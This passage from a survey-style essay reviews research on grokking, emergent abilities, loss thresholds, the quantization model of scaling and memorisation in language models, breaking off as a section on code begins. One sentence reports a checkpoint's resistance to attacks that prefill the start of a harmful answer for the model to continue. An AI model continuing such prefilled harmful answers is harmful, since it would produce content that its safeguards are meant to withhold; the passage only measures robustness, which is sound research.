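In modular addition, every number in the test also appears in the training examples, and only the pairings are new. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, set a harder test. They invented a world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each, and trained an eight-layer Transformer on all the facts plus many conclusions that follow from two of them. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. They held back some conclusions for testing. They also chose 5% of the facts and showed the model those facts in training, but no conclusions drawn from them.

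The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on the held-back conclusions had never exceeded 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. But its accuracy on conclusions that combined the facts in the 5% was still zero after 2 million steps.

The circuit explains this failure. The lower layers look up the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle), and the upper layers look up the second (Michelle was born in 1964). The upper layers therefore need their own copy of any fact that comes second. Training does not reward storing that copy if the fact never comes second in a training example. The model then has the fact only in its lower layers and cannot use it in the second step, even though it has learned to combine other facts.

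When the task was to compare two entities, such as deciding which of two people is younger, the model again generalised late, but this time it also succeeded on facts it had seen only on their own. In this task the model can look up both ages at once in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

This is the clearest evidence here against completeness. The model had grokked composition by the usual standard, and it would have scored almost perfectly on a test drawn from the familiar 95% of facts. Larger models learned in fewer steps but failed in the same way, as did models trained on more data.

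Wang and colleagues also dispute that a critical amount of data causes the switch. In their experiments, the switch depended on the number of conclusions per fact. In one setting, with nine conclusions for each of the familiar facts, a model that memorised everything would have to store about 382,000 items, while one that combined facts would need at most 80,000, even if it stored each fact twice. Increasing the number of conclusions per fact made generalisation come sooner, but adding more entities at the same ratio did not. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) reports that grokking also occurs on questions about real facts, once the data is augmented to make it more suitable.

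*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) later found that composition breaks down in the same place. Models could sometimes use an unfamiliar fact in the first step, because its result happened to resemble those of familiar facts, but they needed direct training examples for the second step.

Changing the architecture helps to some extent. When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, so that both could use the same stored facts, the model began to succeed on unfamiliar cases too, though much more slowly. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that even after grokking, a network with shared parameters did not reason about new facts as well as expected. It also found that a network can grok without forming the circuit that generalises, or form that circuit without grokking.

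In these experiments the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that first writes "Barack's wife is Michelle" can use that sentence as input and look up her date of birth with the same layers that found her name, so it may not need a second copy of the fact.

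## Do large models acquire abilities at a loss threshold, and keep them?

A small network can switch sharply from memorising sums to adding. A language model might behave differently, because it learns thousands of things at once from text it mostly sees only once. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether a language model has to reach a particular loss before it can do a task at all.

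### One curve for 31 models

They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on only 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All 31 used the same architecture, the same corpus (four parts English to one part Chinese) and the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Over 93% of the documents appeared only once in training, so training loss should be close to held-out loss.

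The researchers tested the models on six English tests and six similar Chinese ones, covering trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and mathematical word problems. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal. On most tests, plotting scores against compute did not give a single curve.

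On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start of training. The other four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), GSM8K (word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three of the long-trained models did no better than chance until their loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then their scores gradually climbed. At that loss, the typical probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next is about 11%. Du and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple formula:

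score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f(L) grows as L falls.

This is good evidence for a threshold, but only three training runs showed the rise; the 28 other models stayed close to chance on all four tests. Du and colleagues also found that scores tracked loss in LLaMA and Pythia, two model families from other developers, except early in the training of the largest LLaMA model. They couldn't confirm the threshold in either family, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not published intermediate scores on those tests.

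The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this corpus and tokeniser. If another tokeniser produced tokens that were 25% longer on average, a model that predicted the same text equally well would have a loss of 2.75 nats per token. A corpus with more boilerplate would lower the average loss without improving the model's exam results. So it makes no sense to compare 2.2 with the 1.97 that the refitted scaling law gives for Chinchilla, or to look for the same threshold in another developer's loss curve.

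A model that has just started to beat chance is a long way from full generalisation. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A model that scores 30% has passed the threshold but still gets 70% of the questions wrong. The experiment shows the loss at which improvement starts on four tests, but not a loss at which a model has mastered arithmetic word problems, let alone all of arithmetic.

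It is also not obvious why average loss on web pages should predict exam scores, since, as Du and colleagues point out, a model's loss on a particular answer is a different quantity from its average loss on the corpus. Models trained on the same text in the same way probably learn things in roughly the same order, so their average loss shows how much of that sequence they have learned. If so, a loss of 2.2 marks a stage in one training recipe, and models trained with a different recipe could acquire the same ability at a different loss.

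### Does the choice of metric create the jump?

A 2022 paper by Jason Wei and others listed "emergent abilities", which large models had and smaller ones lacked. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score the tests creates most of the sudden jumps in ability.

Suppose an answer is five tokens long and is marked correct only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found mostly smooth curves when they replotted the data with continuous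 metrics, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One of these, the probability the model gave to the correct option, also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain that a model can improve its score without learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always chooses A with complete confidence scores 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 is therefore evidence of skill, and the models got below it only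 after the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects the smooth Brier curves in the mirage paper, where by their reckoning only the largest model beat guessing.

This answers the objection for multiple-choice exams but not for the word problems in GSM8K, where a model has to get several steps right and the paper reports no continuous metric. The flat stretch in GSM8K accuracy could still hide steady progress. The exam results are also unlikely to come from models knowing the answers but not how to pick a letter, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

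Other work suggests that the choice of metric can't explain every jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet, still show jumps under other metrics. It also criticises the mirage paper's definition of a jump, which would not have counted scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size.

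*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines their initial parameters and other random choices in training. On addition problems longer than those in training, the networks' performance fell into two clusters. The two clusters also appeared under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. Two runs with the same design can therefore end up with different abilities, which makes it hard to infer an ability from a loss curve.

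The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Du and colleagues found that progress starts at a threshold and is gradual after that. This is compatible with there being few real leaps, but it also means that scores from before the threshold would not have revealed the later improvement. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute is partly about what a metric must measure for a change in it to count as mastering a task.

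### Models with the same loss that behave differently

If loss determined ability, two models with the same loss would always be equally able. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for counterexamples close to the entropy floor. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the floor exactly, and trained networks to fill in hidden words. One dataset came from a random grammar that builds each sentence as a tree. To test the networks, they trained a linear classifier to identify the grammatical symbol at a certain place in the tree from the network's internal representation of the sentence. The text does not show this symbol.

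They compared an ordinary network with one trained with an extra objective designed to worsen its performance on such tests without raising its loss. They also worked out how well a giant lookup table would perform if it contained the exact probability of every hidden word.

| Model | Loss, nats (floor 3.196) | Accuracy on symbol A | Accuracy on symbol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
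| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the worst results despite having the lowest possible loss. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off, and that larger networks scored 2 to 7 percentage points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss, depending on the dataset.

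Liu and colleagues attribute this to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Many settings of the parameters reach the lowest possible loss, and Liu and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the randomness in ordinary training pushes a network towards the flatter ones. In their experiments, flatter networks also did better on the tests. On a third grammar task, the spoiled network was more than twice as sharp as the ordinary one and 5.5 points less accurate.

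Du and colleagues reply that these effects appear near the lowest possible loss, which large language models are nowhere near, and that Liu's team trained a classifier or further trained the network for each test instead of prompting it. The lookup table is also limited as evidence because it predicts every hidden word as well as anything could, so it has fully generalised at the task it was built for. It lacks a representation of the grammar that another system can easily use.

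Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give an example where the predictions themselves differ. They trained a Transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules. The first is that the numbers of a's and b's match, and the second is that an a never follows a b. They then gave the network beginnings like "abaa", which already break the second rule, and checked whether its completions still followed the first.

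Such strings never occur in the training distribution, so how the network handles them can't affect the loss. The ordinary network kept the numbers equal 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, while an untrained one never did. Two other networks, which had extra training on helpful or misleading examples, reached the same minimal loss but performed very differently.

Whether 43.7% is a failure to generalise fully depends on how we define the domain. If the domain is strings of a's followed by b's, "abaa" is not a valid input and no answer to it is wrong. Someone who wants the model to have learned "equal numbers" as a separate rule would call 43.7% a failure. Programming has the same ambiguity, since code that doesn't compile is not a valid program, but programmers still expect help with it.

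Reizinger and colleagues also prove a result about inputs that are merely very rare. Some models can learn a new task from examples in the prompt. For one simplified kind of training text, however small an excess loss above zero is allowed, some model within that limit gets the answer wrong on a long enough prompt of this kind. The proof takes a good model and changes its answers on a few sequences so improbable that the change barely affects the loss. It doesn't show that training would produce such a model. The researchers attribute the good behaviour of real models to inductive biases, which are tendencies of the architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others.

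The equal scores that Du's team found therefore depend on keeping the training recipe fixed. They used one architecture, one optimiser and one corpus, and say they did not test other training algorithms. *Nexus* (2026) changes the algorithm so that different parts of the training data produce more similar updates, and reports better downstream results at the same pre-training loss.

### Looking for grokking in a real training run

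Grokking would be another case in which loss does not track ability, because a network could keep learning the rule after its loss had stopped falling. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for this in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers used ten checkpoints, copies of the model that its developers saved at different points in training.

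Li and colleagues counted a training example as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. Examples were memorised at different times, and test scores began to rise steadily only some time later. The delay was longer in mathematics and code than in the other two subjects. They call this local grokking because each group of examples goes through it at a different time.

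They also tracked the route that each example took through the experts. After the loss on a group of examples had settled, related examples increasingly took similar routes, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from layer to layer. In code, the similarity of the routes had a correlation with test scores of 0.93 in absolute value, compared with −0.07 for training loss. However, these correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and the researchers left out those from before the scores began their sustained rise.

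The evidence for grokking in OLMoE is weaker than it looks. The model went through its training text roughly once, so its loss on an example could be low before it had seen that example. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation. By contrast, the network that Power's team trained on division had clearly memorised its examples, because for a long time it could solve almost no other problems.

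The researchers' choice of test questions is also a problem. They concentrated on questions that the model eventually answered correctly and grouped them by when its answers became reliable. Accuracy on each group will therefore rise around that time, whatever the reason. They then matched these groups to training examples with similar wording. The study shows that routing keeps changing while the loss on those examples is flat, but not that a model first memorises a subject and then discovers its rules.

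### Abilities that come and go

All this work assumes that a model keeps an ability once it has it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using checkpoints of OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). The developers of both families publish their training data and intermediate checkpoints, with hundreds of checkpoints for OLMo3 and just over 40 for Apertus. The researchers wrote six kinds of prompt in which following a tempting pattern gives one answer and doing the actual task gives another.

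| Test | What the prompt contains | Question | Answer from the pattern | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Film reviews with the labels swapped, so that praise is "Negative" | A new favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answer | Equations whose solution is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
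| What sounds true | Obviously true and obviously false claims | Does a day on Mercury last longer than its year? | False | True |
| Intuition | No examples | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure, such as Hitler's alias and the name of his dog | Who is your doctor? | None in particular | Theo Morell |

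On the successive-answers test, OLMo3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. It lost and regained the behaviour within 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of its training to that point. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping and found it in both model families and on all six tests.

Accuracy also swung between checkpoints on the persona test, though less severely. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the 32-billion-parameter model identified Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. There were only five questions per person, so a different answer to one question could move the score by up to 20 points. The arithmetic test had 494 questions, so this can't explain the swings there.

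Meanwhile, the loss and the scores on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematical word problems, looked smooth, so someone who watched only those would have had no sign that anything was happening. This fits with the findings of Du's team, who also tested on ordinary benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues tried several dull explanations:

- The models might have been struggling with the answer format. In every test except the persona one, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers directly, so the model didn't have to write anything.
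- The metric might have turned small changes into large ones. But the swings also appeared in the gap between the two probabilities, which is continuous.
- Training might jitter from step to step. The researchers restarted training from a checkpoint for a single step, even with a very high learning rate, and the probabilities hardly moved.
- The good solution might lie between neighbouring checkpoints. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them.
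- The models might have had too little training. In fact they had between 9 and 90 times as much as the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for their size.

The single-step experiment rules out less than the others. Neighbouring OLMo3 checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart, which is many steps, so a slower drift back and forth could still be a normal result of optimisation.

OLMo3 7B scored close to zero throughout training when it had to count letters after a run of identical answers, and it usually gave the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem. The 32-billion-parameter model gave the intended answers more often, though it could suddenly stop doing so. But the larger model uses more than four times as much compute per token, and among models that had used the same compute, the larger ones had no advantage.

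The two "modes" also don't apply to a whole model. With flipped labels, a checkpoint's score on one set of film reviews correlated only moderately (0.43) with its score on another set, and hardly at all with its score on sorting questions by topic. The correlation was strong only between paraphrases of the same reviews. Correlations were higher in larger models, which suggests that their habits are more general.

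### Competing circuits

Wen and colleagues think that the model first learns shallow circuits that copy or continue a pattern, and later learns circuits that infer the task. In their view, both kinds remain in the model and compete for its limited capacity. Which kind dominates may depend on the text the model was recently trained on.

One experiment supports the part about recent text. The researchers continued training a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on data from selected stretches of the original run. With data from stretches where the model had moved towards the intended answers on the successive-answers test, it settled on those answers. With data from stretches where it had moved towards the pattern, it settled on the pattern, and with randomly chosen data it kept switching between the two. The researchers describe this result as preliminary, and it is surprising because the developers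 had shuffled the training data, so every stretch of 20 billion tokens should contain nearly the same mixture of text.

Nobody has traced the circuits behind these modes. Wen and colleagues first defined the modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits", in a blog post in May 2026. In their September paper, they describe them more loosely as kinds of computation. Earlier research had found parts of networks that copy patterns, continue sequences or represent a task, but Wen and colleagues infer which of these determines the output from the answers alone. In modular addition, by contrast, Nanda's team could remove the frequencies the network relied on and see it fail.

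The study also bears on Branwen's assumption that training favours simple solutions. Wen and colleagues measured the complexity of each checkpoint's internal activity in several ways and checked whether simpler checkpoints followed the intended rule more often. The best correlations averaged between 0.35 and 0.56, but choosing the best layer of the network gives about 0.4 even for a random measure. Checkpoints that did well could be simple or complex by these measures. The results don't support Branwen's assumption, but they don't refute it either, since activity in a network is a crude stand-in for the simplicity of the rule it has learned. The blog post expresses more optimism about models' tendency to generalise and less confidence in "any simple phase-transition model".

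### What trick prompts can show

Results on these toy prompts, such as subtracting 60 from 68 after a run of misleading answers, predicted a difference between two checkpoints after further training. Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of OLMo3 32B, one after 4.5 trillion tokens of training that did well on the toy tests and one after 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training in following instructions, the earlier one was also better at resisting attacks in which someone writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue (53% against 21%). This is only one pair of checkpoints, chosen for their contrast, although the 4.5-trillion one also beat other checkpoints from nearby in training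 and from the end of pre-training.

The prompts can't show whether a model has lost a skill. OLMo3 32B could still do ordinary word problems throughout, so it is unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens and remembered soon afterwards. More probably, the model had the skill all along and its tendency to use it changed. The tests measure which of two tendencies a model follows when a prompt puts them in conflict. They also require an immediate answer from models that have had only pre-training, and a model that writes out its working might resist the pattern.

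The distinction gives only limited support to the claim that a model masters a domain once its loss is low enough. Even if we can say the model had learned subtraction by 2.17 trillion tokens, it had not fully generalised, because a subtraction problem is still a valid input when misleading answers come before it.

A lower loss might not fix the problem. Each prompt in the successive-answers test contains 32 sums whose answers count up from 1 to 32. In real documents, such a list will often continue with 33, and pre-training rewards the model for predicting what the document contains, even if that is not the correct answer to the sum. A perfect predictor of web text might therefore give 33 a considerable probability.

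## How do parameters and data decide what is learned, and in what order?

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, yet some of its abilities appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for both in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, called quanta, such as facts, rules of grammar and methods for adding numbers. On this account, a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. It therefore improves in a domain by learning common skills before rare ones.

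### A smooth curve made of small jumps

Rank the skills by how often they help to predict a token. Michaud and colleagues assume that the share of tokens that depend on the skill at rank k is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that a token costs the model b nats on average before it has learned the relevant skill, and a nats afterwards. Learning skill k then lowers the average loss by (b − a)·p_k. A model that has learned the first n skills still has an excess loss of

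(b − a) · Σ p_k ≈ (b − a) / (α·ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

with the sum running over all the skills after the nth. The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The result is a power law in n, even though the model learned every skill in a single jump.

The jumps in average loss are too small to see. If α is 0.34, the parameter exponent that Hoffmann's team published, the most common skill accounts for 28% of tokens and the thousandth most common for about one token in 37,000. If learning a skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by 2 nats, learning the thousandth lowers the average loss by 0.00005 nats. Each halving of a model's excess loss requires about 7.7 times as many skills.

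Two more assumptions connect this to the scaling law. If every skill needs the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its size. If a model must see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, the amount of data determines how far down the list of skills the model can get.

If one skill is 1,000 times rarer than another, a model needs about 1,000 times as much training text to get enough examples of it. The rarer skill is 1,000^(1/1.34), or about 170, times further down the list of skills ranked by frequency, so a model that stores every skill up to that point needs about 170 times as many parameters. Compute grows with the product of parameters and data, so it is about 170,000 times higher.

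If a model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens has just learned the most common skill in a domain, learning a skill 1,000 times rarer would take 17 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, which is well within what developers can do. A skill a million times rarer than the most common one would take 3 trillion parameters and 2 quadrillion tokens, over a hundred times the 15-trillion-token corpus mentioned earlier.

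On this account, there is no particular loss at which a model masters programming. It learns `for` loops long before it learns how a rarely used library handles leap seconds, and nothing special happens to the loss when it learns the last skill, if there is a last one. A model can learn a whole domain at once only if the domain depends on a single skill, or on several that are about equally common. Modular addition is such a domain, because one method covers every sum.

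The frequency bound described earlier showed that a language model could have a low average loss and still lack rare skills entirely. If Michaud and colleagues' model is right, the skills that language models lack are in fact the rare ones, which makes the bound less of a technicality than it may seem.

### How well does the model fit?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data built to have the structure it assumes. Each input was a string of 600 bits. The first 500 bits selected one of 500 puzzles, and the answer depended on whether three particular bits among the other 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles were much more common than others. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. This shows that many small jumps can produce a scaling law, but not that they do so in language.

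The evidence from language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. The loss dropped sharply at a particular model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. They can explain the improvement at several sizes if most tokens depend on several skills, but they concede that it might be simpler to suppose that learning is gradual. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

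They then tried to find the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters each token would change in training, assuming that tokens requiring the same skill change the same parameters. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with rank along a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible, but an uncertainty that large makes this a weak test of the theory.

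The scaling law provides a stricter test of the quanta model, which predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1) when the parameter exponent is α. Hoffmann's published parameter exponent implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. But the refitted parameter exponent of 0.348 implies 0.26, about five standard errors below the refitted data exponent of 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. Its alternative, the Domino model, has equal exponents for parameters and steps. This is closer to published results, though the paper does not claim that the model fully describes scaling.

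The mismatch changes the result of the worked example. If we keep the ranking of skills but use the refitted data exponent, a skill 1,000 times rarer needs only about 130 times as much data. The model would then learn the rarer skill from about an eighth as many examples as the common one.

One possible reason is that skills share structure. A model that can count in Spanish and Italian probably needs few examples to count in Portuguese. Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent, but acknowledge that it might be more realistic for some to depend on others. Dependence could also delay a skill. Long division may be common in a corpus, but a model can't do it before it can subtract. How completely a model learns a domain depends a great deal on how much structure the domain's skills share. A model could learn most of the rare cases with little extra training if they follow from the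 common ones, but if every library has its own arbitrary conventions, it has to learn them one by one.

### What a small model misses

Under the quanta model, a network that is too small stops partway down the list however much text it is trained on. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scaling law already implies such a limit, because with unlimited data the data term vanishes but the parameter term remains. In the refitted formula, a model with 1 billion parameters would still have an excess loss of 0.36 nats with unlimited text, more than twice Chinchilla's 0.16. Matching Chinchilla would take at least 10 billion parameters. The results for unlimited text are extrapolations, and Huang and colleagues note that the power law may not hold that far out.

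One study of what small models miss trained networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some much more common than others. Each task required several features, and a network's width limited how many it could represent. The study proves that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by the feature's importance to it.

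For example, suppose one task makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 10%, and each has a main feature of importance 1 and a minor feature of importance 0.25.

| Feature | Utility | Width at which the network learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, main | 0.9 | 1 |
| Common task, minor | 0.225 | 2 |
| Rare task, main | 0.1 | 3 |
| Rare task, minor | 0.025 | 4 |

A network with room for two features uses both for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, although it could have learned the rare task perfectly if trained on that alone. In the experiments, losses on the 32 tasks matched such predictions, and training for up to ten times as long did not help the small networks.

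Huang and colleagues also studied how wide networks learn a task they rarely see. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then presented it in one concentrated batch, keeping its overall share of the data the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but lost it before the next, because updates from the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept some of what they had learned and added to it. Whether a network learns a skill therefore depends on the gaps between examples, which must be shorter for a small network, as well as on the number of examples. In the simplest version of the quanta model, only the number matters.

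The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they had inserted two kinds of made-up puzzle. One was modular addition. In the other, 100 arbitrary tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to compare two of them. Each puzzle had 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them. The puzzles appeared from about 1,000 times per batch to once every ten batches.

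Larger models learned the puzzles even when they appeared less often in the training data. They also did better on unseen pairs, so they were not just memorising more examples. On modular addition, only the larger models grokked, and only when the puzzle was fairly common.

This is good evidence that size helps with rare skills under realistic training. The evidence about unlimited data is weaker because it comes from the regression networks and from extrapolating the scaling law, not from tests of language models trained for much longer than usual. The results suggest that making a rare skill more common in the training data could be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model. They do not mean that a small model is incapable of the skill.

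### The data sets the order

Scale determines how closely a model can match its training data, while the content of that data determines what the model learns. The order in which it learns things need not match what people find difficult. A mathematics textbook can be easier to predict than a personal blog, because much of each proof follows from the lines before it, whereas a blog contains details, such as the names of relatives, that can't be inferred from the earlier text. A model trained on raw web pages learns research mathematics late mainly because those pages contain so little of it. Learning celebrity gossip and the habits of forum users lowers its loss more.

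If developers train a model mostly on mathematics, the same skills are among the first it learns, and a much smaller model can learn them. Developers can therefore get what looks like the effect of scale by choosing better text.

The variety of examples matters as well as their frequency. If a thousand pages each explain recursion differently, learning the common idea may take less of a model's capacity than storing every explanation. Generalising has no such advantage if the thousand pages are identical. The quanta model does not distinguish these cases, since both count as a thousand uses of a skill.

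### The gap between training loss and held-out loss

A larger model might reach a lower training loss just by memorising more, in which case its held-out loss would fall behind. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, prove an upper limit on the gap between the two. The idea is that a network cannot have adapted itself to the accidents of every training token if it fits into far fewer bits than its training text. Their limit is

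gap ≤ C·log V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + Q

C is the compressed size of the network, in nats per training token, and V is the number of different tokens. Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The third term is the penalty for a step that stops the model from giving any token a probability near zero. Q is the rise in training loss from rounding the network's parameters to compress it.

The paper's example is a typical case with 50,000 different tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits for each parameter after rounding. C is then about 0.1, and the four terms add up to roughly 1.8 nats per token. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats, so the limit rules something out, but it is about eleven times Chinchilla's entire excess loss. The limit strictly applies only to the rounded and adjusted version of the network.

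The limit that Finzi and colleagues computed for Pythia models got tighter as the models grew, because Σ and Q both fell. The largest term did not shrink, because they gave every model the same number of bits per parameter. A different estimate, based on how the loss fell during training, suggests that the information in a model grows only as roughly the square root of its parameter count. If so, the whole limit keeps shrinking with scale, although at Pythia's sizes this version is looser than the first.

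The result limits how much worse a model does on new text than on its training text, but not how badly it does on both. A small model could therefore miss rare skills permanently without contradicting this result. A model that never learned a skill does badly on it in both training and held-out text, so the skill adds nothing to the gap between them. An untrained network that gives every token the same probability has no gap at all.

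The bounds also concern an average over next tokens from the same source, in contexts taken from the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish how well a model handles complete sequences, and that the quality of the text it generates might matter more. So the bounds are evidence against the idea that large models reach a low loss only by memorising, but they don't establish whether the models generalise fully.

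### Memorising more and generalising better

Larger models memorise more of their training text. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues compared Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order (*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, 2023). They gave each model 32 tokens from a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

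| Parameters | Share of its memorised passages that the 12-billion model had also memorised | Share of the 12-billion model's memorised passages that it had memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

The first row implies that the largest model, with 170 times the parameters of the smallest, had memorised about five times as many passages. It had also memorised nearly everything the small models had. We would expect this if models of every size memorised passages in the same order and larger models got further, though passages repeated many times in the training text would be easiest for all of them anyway.

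A model can also pass this test by working out the continuation, as it can work out the answer to 2^100. Biderman and colleagues question whether their definition of memorisation is the best one.

Models that memorise more also tend to generalise better. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained under the same conditions, and the smaller ones reproduced less of their training text and did worse on other tasks. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) concludes that memorisation and generalisation develop in parallel during training, and that larger models forget less. Huang and colleagues suggest the two might go together because a model that retains individual examples for longer can accumulate enough of them to find the rule they share.

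Morris and colleagues found that once a model of fixed size has filled its capacity, it stores less about each passage as its training data grows. More text therefore shifts the balance towards generalisation, while more parameters can increase both memorisation and generalisation.

Other studies have found that larger models generalise worse or more slowly. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained very small Transformers on made-up tasks. The smallest could extend arithmetic to new cases but could not memorise facts, while the larger ones memorised the facts but failed on the new arithmetic. Models trained on both tasks together failed on the new arithmetic at every size. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tested whether Pythia models apply newly learned properties to related things in a taxonomy. With the amount of data held fixed, larger models memorised faster but generalised more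 slowly. The study measured only the first 1,000 steps of additional training, so the larger models might have caught up later. Both results suggest that adding parameters without adding data can impair generalisation, but developers usually increase both.

Larger models have memorised more text and have better general skills. Either could raise their scores on a programming test, and we cannot tell from the increase alone how much each contributed.

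## How much of models' skill in common programming languages is recall?

Programming is a good domain for separating recall from skill, because researchers can check an answer by running the program. They can also change a problem so that the memorised answer becomes wrong, and still know the right answer. If low loss leads to full generalisation anywhere, it should do so in code, because there is plenty of training text and models already predict code much better than English.

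The web holds many copies of nearly every textbook exercise in languages as common as Python and Java, along with the solutions, so a model that answers correctly may have memorised the answer.

### The loss on code

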